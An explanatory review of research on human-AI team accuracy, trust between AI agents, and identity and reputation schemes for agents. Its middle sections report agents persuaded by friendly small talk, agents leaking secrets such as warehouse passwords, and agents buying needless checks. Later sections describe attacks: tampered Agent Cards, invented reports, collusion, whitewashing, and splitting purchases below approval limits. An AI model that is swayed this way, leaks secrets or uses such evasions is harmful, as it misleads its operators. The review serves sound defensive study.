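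If a system could reliably identify its wrong answers, it could correct or withhold them instead of warning users about them. Live warnings therefore seem most useful when the system can detect that an answer is doubtful but cannot find a better one.

### People with AI compared with either alone

Most of these remedies aim to make a person and an AI more accurate together than either would be alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often this happens in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

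People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. People classified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

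A simpler habit, favoring one's own answers, could produce the same pattern. Suppose a person keeps 80% of her right answers when the AI is wrong and accepts 50% of the AI's right answers when she is wrong. Of 100 cases, both are right on 58 and both are wrong on 8. If only she is right on 22 and only the AI is right on 12, she scores 80 alone and about 82 with its help. If the 22 and 12 are swapped, the AI scores 80 alone and she scores about 79 with its help. She is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both situations, but favoring her own answers helps when she is more accurate than the AI and hurts when she is less accurate.

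The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI showed a loss in decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) but a gain in tasks such as writing (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and argue that explanations fail when people can't learn from the results. Suppose an AI's explanation for judging a hotel review fake is that it contains the word "luxury". A user who later learns which reviews were fake can find out whether that is a good reason. Without this feedback, she can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

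In experiments that offered explanations without feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none randomly assigned some participants to receive it. Other differences between the experiments could therefore explain the result, and a randomised comparison is needed.

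The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the losses might be disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Excluding unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

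AI agents found and selected the papers for the 2026 analysis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked small samples, and an AI from a different company found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. This is reassuring, but different models can make the same mistakes. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which used models weaker than current ones. If AI becomes better than people at more tasks and people keep relying on it in the same way, the earlier results suggest that their contributions will more often lower its accuracy.

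Unlike the 2024 analysis, the new one found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. But accepting more advice from an AI that performs better than they do would also raise people's scores, so this finding does not show that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

AI help can make experts less accurate on some tasks. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams* (2026) compared teams that tried to reproduce published research. Teams with AI assistance did not do measurably better than teams without it, and they detected fewer major errors. AI working largely on its own reproduced only 37% of the results, so experts still had much to contribute.

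Dividing the work may avoid part of the problem. If an AI does only the parts of a task it does better than a person, the person does not have to decide in every case whether to accept its advice. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better performance relative to both people alone and the better of the two partners alone. The researchers treat this as an idea to test, because the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways.

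## How AI agents decide whether to trust one another

When a seller's agent tells a company's purchasing agent that a batch of pumps meets the specification, the purchasing agent can accept the claim or ask for test results. The seller's agent may also ask how much the company is willing to spend, or request payment before delivery. The purchasing agent shows trust if it accepts the claim, reveals how much the company would spend, agrees to pay in advance or skips a check it could have made.

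A language model does not remember earlier conversations unless software stores notes about them and adds the notes to its input. Apart from its training, an agent's trust therefore depends on its developer's instructions, the current conversation and any stored notes. For example, a purchasing agent's instructions may describe a supplier as reliable, the supplier's agent may be friendly, and the notes may record five good deliveries. The past deliveries, unlike the friendliness, are evidence about the next batch. The reliability of the instructions depends on how much their author knew about the supplier.

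In an early study, Chengxing Xie and colleagues (2024) gave language models human personas and had them play several versions of the trust game that economists use in experiments with people. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' behaviour as similar to people's. The similarity is hard to interpret, because a model playing a human character may just reproduce what it has learned about how people play. The game also doesn't show how an agent handles claims, secrets or checks, which later experiments tested more directly.

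### Friendly conversation and stated trust

In July 2025 Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each test paired two copies of the same model, one as trustor and one as trustee. The researchers tried to build trust in three ways:

- Small talk: the trustee had instructions to build rapport, and the copies sent each other three messages each. In some versions the trustee also had instructions to use humour, pay compliments or offer help.
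- A scripted past: the trustor's input included a friendly conversation that the researchers had written, for example between partners planning a podcast.
- Instructions: the trustor's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) described a relationship with the trustee, such as that of a long-time collaborator. Some tests combined this with small talk.

None of these gave the trustor any evidence that the trustee was reliable.

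The researchers then measured trust in three ways. The trustee asked the trustor 18 questions from John Rempel and colleagues' trust scale for couples, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" It also offered investment games with imaginary budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. Finally, it tried to persuade the trustor to change its answer to either a contentious yes-or-no question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, or a question about which of two politicians had done more good. The trustee used the same argument regardless of what had come before, so any difference in how often it worked came from the earlier conversation or the instructions.

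With no attempt to build trust, the argument changed between 36% and 78% of answers to the contentious questions, depending on the model. Small talk unrelated to the questions raised the average share of changed answers by about 16 to 18 percentage points. This extra trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Telling the trustor only that it was talking to another language model added about one percentage point, so the increase from small talk was not simply due to a preference for other language models.

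The effect of the instructions is less clearly a matter of trust. Several system prompts told the trustor to welcome disagreement or be open to persuasion, and a model that then changes its answer may just be following them. The small talk came with no such instructions. But the researchers did not test a neutral conversation of the same length, so they cannot tell whether friendliness mattered or whether any conversation would have had the same effect.

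The three measures often gave conflicting results. One system prompt described the trustee as "a trusted confidant who knows your blind spots". The table shows how far this prompt moved each measure, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Measure | Prompt alone | Prompt and small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated faith in the trustee | +6.5 | +12.0 |
| Share of the $100,000 budget invested | +12.1 | −12.9 |
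| Answers changed on contentious questions | +10.8 | +17.9 |

Adding small talk made the trustor profess more faith and change its answers more often, but invest much less.

Buyl and colleagues compared how all 24 variants of their methods affected stated faith, investment and persuasion. The variants that raised stated faith most tended to raise investment in the $1,000 games least, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Stated faith was almost unrelated to persuasion (0.13 for the contentious questions and −0.14 for the politicians), while the two persuasion tests agreed closely with each other (0.88). Most correlations between different kinds of measure were weak, so it is safest to conclude that stated trust is a poor predictor of behaviour, not that it predicts the opposite.

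One reason may be that the trustee asked the questions about itself. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the answers reflect social cues and sycophancy. Some questions, such as whether the trustee would ever be unfaithful, also suit couples better than AI agents. A company that wants to know whether its purchasing agent trusts a supplier too readily would learn more by testing whether the purchasing agent accepts a false claim from the supplier's agent than by asking its agent directly.

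### Trust and the sharing of secrets

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined whether agents disclose more to partners they trust. One agent held sensitive information, such as a warehouse password, and another asked for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and recorded 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios. They counted how often the agent's final answer went beyond the minimum the task required:

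excess disclosure = exchanges with more than the minimum / all exchanges

These are the rates for four models that ran on the same software:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The software that passed messages between the agents also affected the results. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek's rate was 0.12 with one program and 0.38 with another.

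Xu and colleagues conclude that trust between agents makes them leak information. By their own account, though, their trust setting worked by adjusting how strictly an agent applied limits on disclosure and how much detail it added. Looser limits and more detail would increase disclosure even without trust, so part of the increase follows from the design. Isolating the effect of trust would require changing only what the agent believes about its partner.

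The prompts also sometimes gave the agent good reasons for its attitude. In one scenario, the commander of a Mars colony controls scarce medical supplies. In the low-trust version, the medical officer who asks for them has misused supplies before, and in the high-trust version he has proved responsible. It is sensible for an agent to refuse the first officer and help the second.

Disclosure is also sometimes justified. In another scenario, a gold warehouse catches fire, and the manager cannot move the gold without help from an employee who needs the password. The strictest form of Xu and colleagues' measure counts any sensitive information shared as excess, even if the company would lose its gold by withholding it.

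The second half of the paper's claimed paradox is that trust also helps agents complete their tasks. For Llama-3-8B, the paper reports success rates of about 0.05 at low trust, 0.22 without a trust label and 0.71 at high trust. These match the model's disclosure rates, and the graph cited as evidence plots disclosure. The paper does not define a separate measure of success, so the experiment gives no usable evidence that higher trust improved the agents' work.

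The same lack of a success measure limits the results for the two defences Xu and colleagues tested. Splitting secrets among several agents reduced Llama-3-8B's disclosure at high trust from 0.71 to 0.38, and a guardian agent that reviewed messages reduced it to 0.36. Xu and colleagues say the defences did not materially harm task success, but the results don't show how many useful disclosures the defences also blocked.

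Even with these flaws, the results show that a developer's settings can greatly change what an agent reveals. Urgency may also matter, since disclosure averaged 0.41 in scenarios with emergencies or unexpected requests, but 0.20 when someone impersonated an authorised person. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents recognise open deception more easily.

### Measuring trust by the checks an agent skips

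In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a developer's prompt set the level of trust. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, instead let agents form their own view of a partner over a series of games, and measured trust by how much the agents paid to check one another's work.

In each game, four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or submit a password that relies on its teammates' answers.

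A correct password frees every agent still alive. A wrong one kills the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and the others score nothing. Skipping a check therefore saves a coin but risks death, and checking for too long is also dangerous.

Agents A, B and C were copies of the model under test. The fourth agent, D, followed a script that determined which games it answered correctly. The game never announced D's errors, so the other agents had to infer them from conflicting answers or from the death of a teammate who had submitted a wrong password.

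Some models are cautious by default and check often, so a high number of checks doesn't necessarily show distrust. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that kept no notes between games. If the version with notes checks less after a run of successes, the difference reflects what it has learned about its team. The table shows how many checks the three copies made per game.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Reduction | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
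|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models learned to check much less, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's reduction fell in between, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether it was statistically significant.

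A model could also check less because it had learned that checks are expensive. Chen replies that D's record would then make no difference to the number of checks, whereas GPT-5.1 made almost three times as many when D had failed in the first game as when D had always been right. This reply is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made the same number of checks in both cases.

The totals also measure trust in the team more than trust in D. With no memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at D's puzzle, or about 0.2 per game. When D was always right, GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game, and only about 0.14 of those can have been checks on D. Most of the reduction came from checking the other copies of GPT-5.1 less. Claude Opus 4.6 made 3.5 fewer checks, and D accounted for roughly one of them.

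### How agents respond to a partner's failures

To test whether failures break established trust, Chen had D give right answers for three games and wrong ones in the next two. In the games D got right, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages include the three games before the first failure, so they probably understate how much the failures increased checking.

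An agent has less trust to lose when its partner fails in the very first game, but that failure can prevent trust from forming. After such a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as if it had no memory, even though D was right in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up checking D less often than they would a stranger, but more often than a flawless partner.

Models also differed in whom they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at D from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet kept it at about a quarter, an even split across the four puzzles. Chen describes this as re-checking the whole team, which wastes coins on teammates who have done nothing wrong. But after failures in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. They may need more evidence than GPT-5.1 before they single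 out a partner.

The models checked D less again as it kept giving right answers, but after 11 games most still checked it more than they checked a flawless partner. With a partner that had a clean record, checking fell to that lower level within a few games. Among people, too, one failure can outweigh several kept promises.

The timing of failures also affected recovery. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed only 24% of its checks at D, and Opus 37%. Neither model's total number of checks changed much, so the timing mainly affected which agent they checked. Part of the difference arises because the averages for the spread-out failures include three games in which D had failed only once.

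Chen's explanation is that the agents carry a short running summary from game to game, and two failures in a row are more likely to make them record a simple verdict, such as "D is unreliable." An ideal reasoner would not treat the two cases this way. If D's reliability were fixed, the timing of the failures would not matter, and if it could change, a failure in game 5 should count for more than one in game 2.

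A good start lowered the share of checks that Opus aimed at D, but raised it for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the two failures had followed three good games, and 55% if D had failed from the start. The shares after a good start and a bad one were 92% and 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins whatever D did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. In the games where D sometimes failed, 84% of GPT-5.1's agents survived, compared with 44% of Flash's, and 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that forcing agents to check as much as possible is not a safe policy. That is true in a game where an agent dies whenever the team hesitates, but an agent like Flash might do best if waiting were harmless and one wrong password killed everybody.

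The ranking of the other models depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned more than Sonnet when D never failed (3.79 coins per agent versus 3.08), but less when D failed in the first two games (1.92 versus 2.71).

The evidence comes from a few runs of one simple game, with five runs per model when D made no mistakes and ten for each pattern of failures. Differences between models are therefore less certain than the large drop in checking within each of the four capable models.

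### Comparing agents with an ideal decision-maker

Chen's method shows whether an agent checks less as it gains experience, but not whether it checks the right amount. Guo and colleagues answered that kind of question for people by comparing their decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents. Its benchmark contains 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three decisions about imperfect partners. Each scenario states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers can calculate the best choice at every step.

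In one scenario, an agent has to complete an X job, then a Y job, then a second X job. It can delegate each job to a partner at no charge, or pay for a backup that always succeeds. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, and the backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X jobs and, separately, a 70% chance of being good at Y jobs. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type of job it is good at and 30% of the time at one it is not. If the agent delegates the first job:

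chance of success = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

A success raises the chance that the partner is good at X jobs from 0.7 to 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875. But a software update then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X jobs, after which it is equally likely to be good or bad at them:

chance that it is good at X after the update = 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

chance that it succeeds at the last job = 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 0.735

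expected loss from delegating the last job = 12 × (1 − 0.735) = 3.18

This expected loss is less than the 3.5 a backup costs, so the agent should delegate again. If the first job had failed, the same steps would give a 51% chance of success and an expected loss of 5.88, so the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect the decision, because it is not evidence about X jobs. An agent that trusted the partner less on all jobs after a failed Y job would waste money on unnecessary backups.

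The agent should also delegate the first job. All three jobs then cost 6.63 on average, compared with 7.54 if it starts with a backup. Of the 0.91 it saves, 0.68 comes from the first job itself and 0.23 from what the agent learns about the partner from the result.

Chu and Huang tested seven models. The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three steps, and how it handled 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test a partner before work began. The test was worth its price in 42 scenarios and not in the other 32.

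| Model | All three choices best | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought, 61 were worth nothing, because no result could have improved a later decision. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test worth 0.046.

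Most models changed their choices in response to evidence, but not always in the right way. In one scenario, an agent should keep a partner on an ordinary contract after good work and switch to a costlier performance contract after bad work. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after good work and an even more protective guaranteed contract after bad work. They adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times. Both would have passed a test that only checked whether the agent became more cautious after bad work.

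Agents can also learn about a partner just by working with it. In one scenario, an agent needs a shipping route and has two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes costs less at first than relying on one (1.837 compared with 1.860), but it shows only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the option that cost slightly more at first but less overall, Claude Sonnet 5 did so once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

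In seven pairs of matched scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought a useful audit every time one was for sale, but never arranged the work so that the results would reveal the same kind of information. Its problem was therefore not a general reluctance to pay for information. Chen's measure is based on the number of checks an agent buys, so it can give an incomplete picture of how the agent learns about its partners.

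In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that an ideal decision-maker would have calculated. This corrected some errors and introduced others. GPT-6 Luna, for example, fixed four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Even with a correct estimate of a partner's reliability, an agent may decide badly whether to rely on it. Similarly, telling people about an AI's uncertainty has often failed to improve their decisions.

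The benchmark tested each model once on each scenario, so the scores do not show how much a model's choices vary. If the researchers' software could not read an answer, the scenario ended and the answer counted as an error, which lowered the scores of Qwen and DeepSeek in particular. DeepSeek's wrong choices were also low-cost, and it ranked second by average cost. Most importantly, every scenario stated how reliable the partners were likely to be and what each mistake would cost, which a purchasing agent has to estimate from messages that may be incomplete or dishonest.

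### Whether agents trust too much or too little

Of these four studies, only Chu and Huang's has a best answer for each decision, so only it can show whether an agent trusted too much or too little. Across the seven models, agents bought 48% of the needless tests and skipped 7% of the useful ones. Checking too much was the more common error, which suggests that the agents trusted too little.

Some models are better described as poor at telling when a test is worth buying. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one almost every time, whether or not it was worth the price. It skipped the test in 3 of the 32 scenarios where skipping was the best choice (9%) and in 2 of the 42 where skipping was a mistake (5%). Telling it to trust its partners more would save it money on needless tests but could also lead it to skip useful ones.

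Buyl and colleagues found that a few friendly messages made agents easier to persuade, which suggests the opposite danger. The two findings are compatible. Offering an agent a test at a stated price, as the benchmark does, may prompt it to buy one, while nothing in an ordinary conversation reminds it that a claim needs checking. The same agent might buy needless tests when offered them and still believe a friendly supplier, but none of these studies gave one model both kinds of task.

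The older results are a poor guide to how much current agents trust one another. Buyl and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Llama-3-8B, which showed the steepest rise in disclosure, is a small model from an earlier generation. Even Chen's results, published in June 2026, come from models that now have successors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both smaller and older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may have failed to reduce its checks because of its age as much as its size.

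Developers also cannot assume that newer models have solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly perfect choices in Chu and Huang's benchmark, which shows that a language model can handle such decisions when the odds are known. But Claude Sonnet 5, tested at the same time, got all three choices right in fewer than two-thirds of the scenarios. The lessons about measurement are more likely to last than the percentages, because any model can state that it trusts a partner without risking anything. To learn how a new model behaves, developers can repeat Chen's test, which requires only ordinary access to the model, a scripted partner and a modest amount of computing.

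## Identity checks and reputation scores for AI agents

A purchasing agent that has bought from a supplier before can consult its notes on past deliveries. When it meets a seller's agent for the first time, it has no notes, and the experiments on small talk between agents suggest that a friendly conversation may sway it instead. The purchasing agent needs to find out who the seller's agent is and whom it works for, what it is authorised to do (such as agree a price or accept payment on the seller's behalf), and how it has behaved towards other buyers.

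A digital signature shows that a message came from whoever holds a particular cryptographic key, and a certificate can link that key to a named company, such as a pump supplier. Neither shows that the company has authorised its agent to offer a discount, or that the company's last ten customers received working pumps.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and other companies introduced in 2025, addresses the second question for purchases. The user signs a "mandate" that records what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and the seller can check it before accepting an order. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that a mandate proves that the user authorised the agent, but not that the agent reasoned soundly. An agent that has misread the specification could still order the wrong pumps under a valid mandate.

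A fraudster can pass both checks by registering a company, obtaining a certificate and authorising his own agent to sell pumps that do not exist. Identity is still useful, because a cheated buyer who knows the seller's identity can sue the seller or warn other buyers about it by name.

### How an agent describes itself

Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, also from 2025, gives agents built by different companies a common way to find and message one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description and version, the network addresses where others can reach it, its capabilities, the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. A pump seller writes its own card, and might list "quotations for industrial pumps" as a skill.

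A buyer's software reads the seller's card before the buyer has any reason to trust the seller. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one software framework for building agents, explains that someone could alter or replace the card to send the buyer's requests to a different server, remove a login requirement or list skills that the real agent lacks.

Version 1.0 of the protocol, which specification.website dates to March 2026, lets publishers guard against this by signing their cards. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the publisher puts the card's contents into a standard form and signs it with a private key. The buyer's software then rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the contents.

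Signing a card remains optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on a software vendor's blog, reports that under the specification a buyer's software should verify any signature on the card. In AG2's framework, developers have to switch on signing and checking separately and decide whose signatures to accept, because an impostor can sign a false card with their own key.

A valid signature from the right company shows only that the company published this card and that nobody has altered it since. The company may still have exaggerated its agent's skills.

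### Six grounds for trusting an unknown agent

Hu and Rong compare six grounds on which agent protocols let one agent trust another. Each depends on assumptions that can fail.

- Endorsement is a signed statement from a third party, such as a laboratory that has tested the seller's pumps. The buyer assumes that the laboratory is honest and careful and that the statement really belongs to this seller. Endorsement fails if the laboratory was negligent, if quality has fallen and nobody has withdrawn the statement, or if the buyer applies it to a product the laboratory never tested.
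- Self-description, as in an Agent Card, assumes good faith, or at least that false claims will come to light later. Lying costs almost nothing, and a language model may also list skills it lacks without any intention to deceive. Self-description is still the only practical source for facts that change by the hour, such as what is in stock.
- Cryptographic proof is evidence that a particular computation took place as described. Special hardware can certify which program ran, and a "zero-knowledge proof" can show that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. This assumes that somebody can specify exactly what needs proving. A proof that a pricing program ran correctly does not show that the price is fair or that the pumps exist. Proofs can also be slow and expensive to produce.
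- Staked money is a deposit that the agent's owner loses if the agent breaks the rules. It assumes that the owner minds the loss and that someone can reliably establish fault. As with a court's fine, the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the gain from cheating. Even then it does not deter a saboteur who accepts the loss, and a large deposit keeps out small firms.
- Reputation assumes that people report honestly, that agents keep the same identity and that they care about future business. It fails if an agent behaves well on small orders until it wins a large one, and then cheats.
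- Restriction limits what an agent can do. A company might require human approval for any payment above $500. This works whatever the agent intends, provided the designers have identified the dangerous actions and can block them. It fails if the agent finds a way round the barrier or does harm within it, for example by making ten bad purchases at $499 each.

A2A relies mainly on agents' descriptions of themselves and on whatever restrictions each company adds. This works better for firms that already know their partners than in an open market. AP2 combines signed mandates with restrictions, such as keeping card details away from the agent.

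Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough and that checks should become stricter as the possible harm grows. An agent that only reads public information could accept a self-description. A small, reversible payment might require a signed request and a modest deposit, while a large payment might require cryptographic proof and a deposit that covers the worst likely loss. They would use reputation only to rank agents that have already passed these checks. They base these recommendations on an analysis of designs and did not test experimentally which combinations work best.

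### Turning past conduct into a score

A seller with eight good deliveries and two bad ones has a success rate of 80%, while a seller with just one delivery, a good one, has a rate of 100% on much weaker evidence. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes a score that takes the amount of evidence into account.

Let p be the seller's true reliability, the chance that any one delivery is good. Before any reports arrive, the method treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the reliability is p, the chance of r good and s bad deliveries in a particular order is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, this expression also shows how plausible each value of p is once the reports are in. The expected reliability is the average of p, weighted by that plausibility:

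expected reliability = ∫ p × pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The lower one equals r! s! / (r + s + 1)!, and the upper one is the same with r + 1 in place of r. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The result is the same as starting every seller with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A new seller scores 0.50, and a seller with one good delivery scores 0.67. Eight good deliveries and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. With 80 good and 20 bad, the score is 0.79, closer to the observed rate of 0.80 because there is more evidence.

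The formula counts every report, no matter who made it. If the seller with a score of 0.75 invents twenty good reports, its score rises to 29/32, or 0.91, although its pumps are no better. Missing reports can also distort the score. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research by Paul Resnick and colleagues, who found that ratings on the auction site eBay were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely related, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated.

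Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. One remedy is to give reports more weight when the transaction was worth more, so that a seller can't build a reputation on cheap sales and then use it for one expensive fraud. People can still get around this by inventing expensive sales.

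A seller may also have changed since the older reports were made. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the weight of every earlier report by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new one arrives. If λ is 1, all reports count equally, and if λ is 0, only the latest one counts. If λ is 0.9, a seller with two bad deliveries followed by eight good ones scores 0.79, while a seller with eight good deliveries followed by two bad ones scores 0.66.

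A drawback of fading is that it discards evidence. With λ = 0.9, the weights of all past reports never add up to more than 10, so even an agent with an endless perfect record cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

AI agents can change more abruptly than most human sellers. An operator can replace an agent's language model overnight while the agent keeps its name and the record it earned with the old model. Hu and Rong suggest putting an agent on probation after a major update, which buyers can do only if they learn about the update.

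### Weighing reports by who made them

Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of reports from agents that have a poor or short record themselves. Suppose a reporter has R good and S bad reports to its own name, and submits r good and s bad reports about a seller. The good ones then count as:

2Rr / [(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R]

If the twenty invented reports come from one reporter with eight good reports and two bad ones, they count as about three, and the seller's score rises to 0.80 instead of 0.91. If they come from new identities with no record, they don't count at all.

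A dishonest seller can respond by first giving its false reporters a record, perhaps by having them praise one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, addresses this problem for file-sharing networks, where some users supplied fake files.

In EigenTrust, each member divides its trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with each one minus its bad ones, counting negative totals as zero. A member's reputation score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the members who give it. Because each score depends on the others, software repeats the calculation until the scores stabilize.

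Suppose there are four agents: a founder's agent, an honest seller and two colluders. The founder's agent gives 90% of its trust to the seller and 10% to a colluder after one good experience. The seller gives all its trust to the founder's agent, and the colluders give all theirs to each other. In every round some trust passes to the colluders and none comes back, so they eventually hold all of it.

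EigenTrust prevents this by reserving a share of trust, a, for members whom the designers trust from the outset:

new standing = (1 − a) × trust received from others + a × share reserved for this member

If a is 0.2 and the founder's agent is the only member trusted at the start, its standing settles at 0.47. The honest seller has 0.34, and the two colluders have 0.19 combined.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with roughly a hundred members. When 40% of members colluded to supply fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of that 10% came from honest members' mistakes, since the simulation made 5% of their files faulty. When no members were trusted at the outset, colluding greatly raised the colluders' reputation scores.

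The method therefore depends on choosing those members well. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and warn that the results get worse if one of them colludes. Competing companies might struggle to agree on whom to choose.

EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files give honest opinions of others. In one simulated attack, some colluders supplied only genuine files and used their good reputations to vouch for partners who supplied only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, the group achieved around 5,000 downloads of fake files, twice as many as when each colluder supplied both kinds.

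### New names and multiple identities

An agent with a bad record can escape it by returning under a new name, a tactic called whitewashing. A seller with two good deliveries and eight bad ones has a beta score of 0.25. Its score resets to 0.50 under a new name.

EigenTrust removes this advantage by starting newcomers at zero, the same score as a member nobody trusts. This leaves other members with no reason to deal with honest newcomers, so Kamvar and colleagues direct 10% of downloads to members with a score of zero. That gives honest newcomers a chance to earn trust, though it also gives dishonest ones a small opportunity to cheat.

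Charging for each new identity is another defence. If a seller gains $500 by cheating and must then buy a new identity, a $600 fee makes cheating unprofitable. An honest seller pays the fee only once, which works out to $2 a sale over 300 sales, but a small firm may never make that many. A market could instead tie each agent to a legally registered company, but the owner would have to spend time and give up privacy. Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms when little is at stake and require a traceable owner when the stakes are high.

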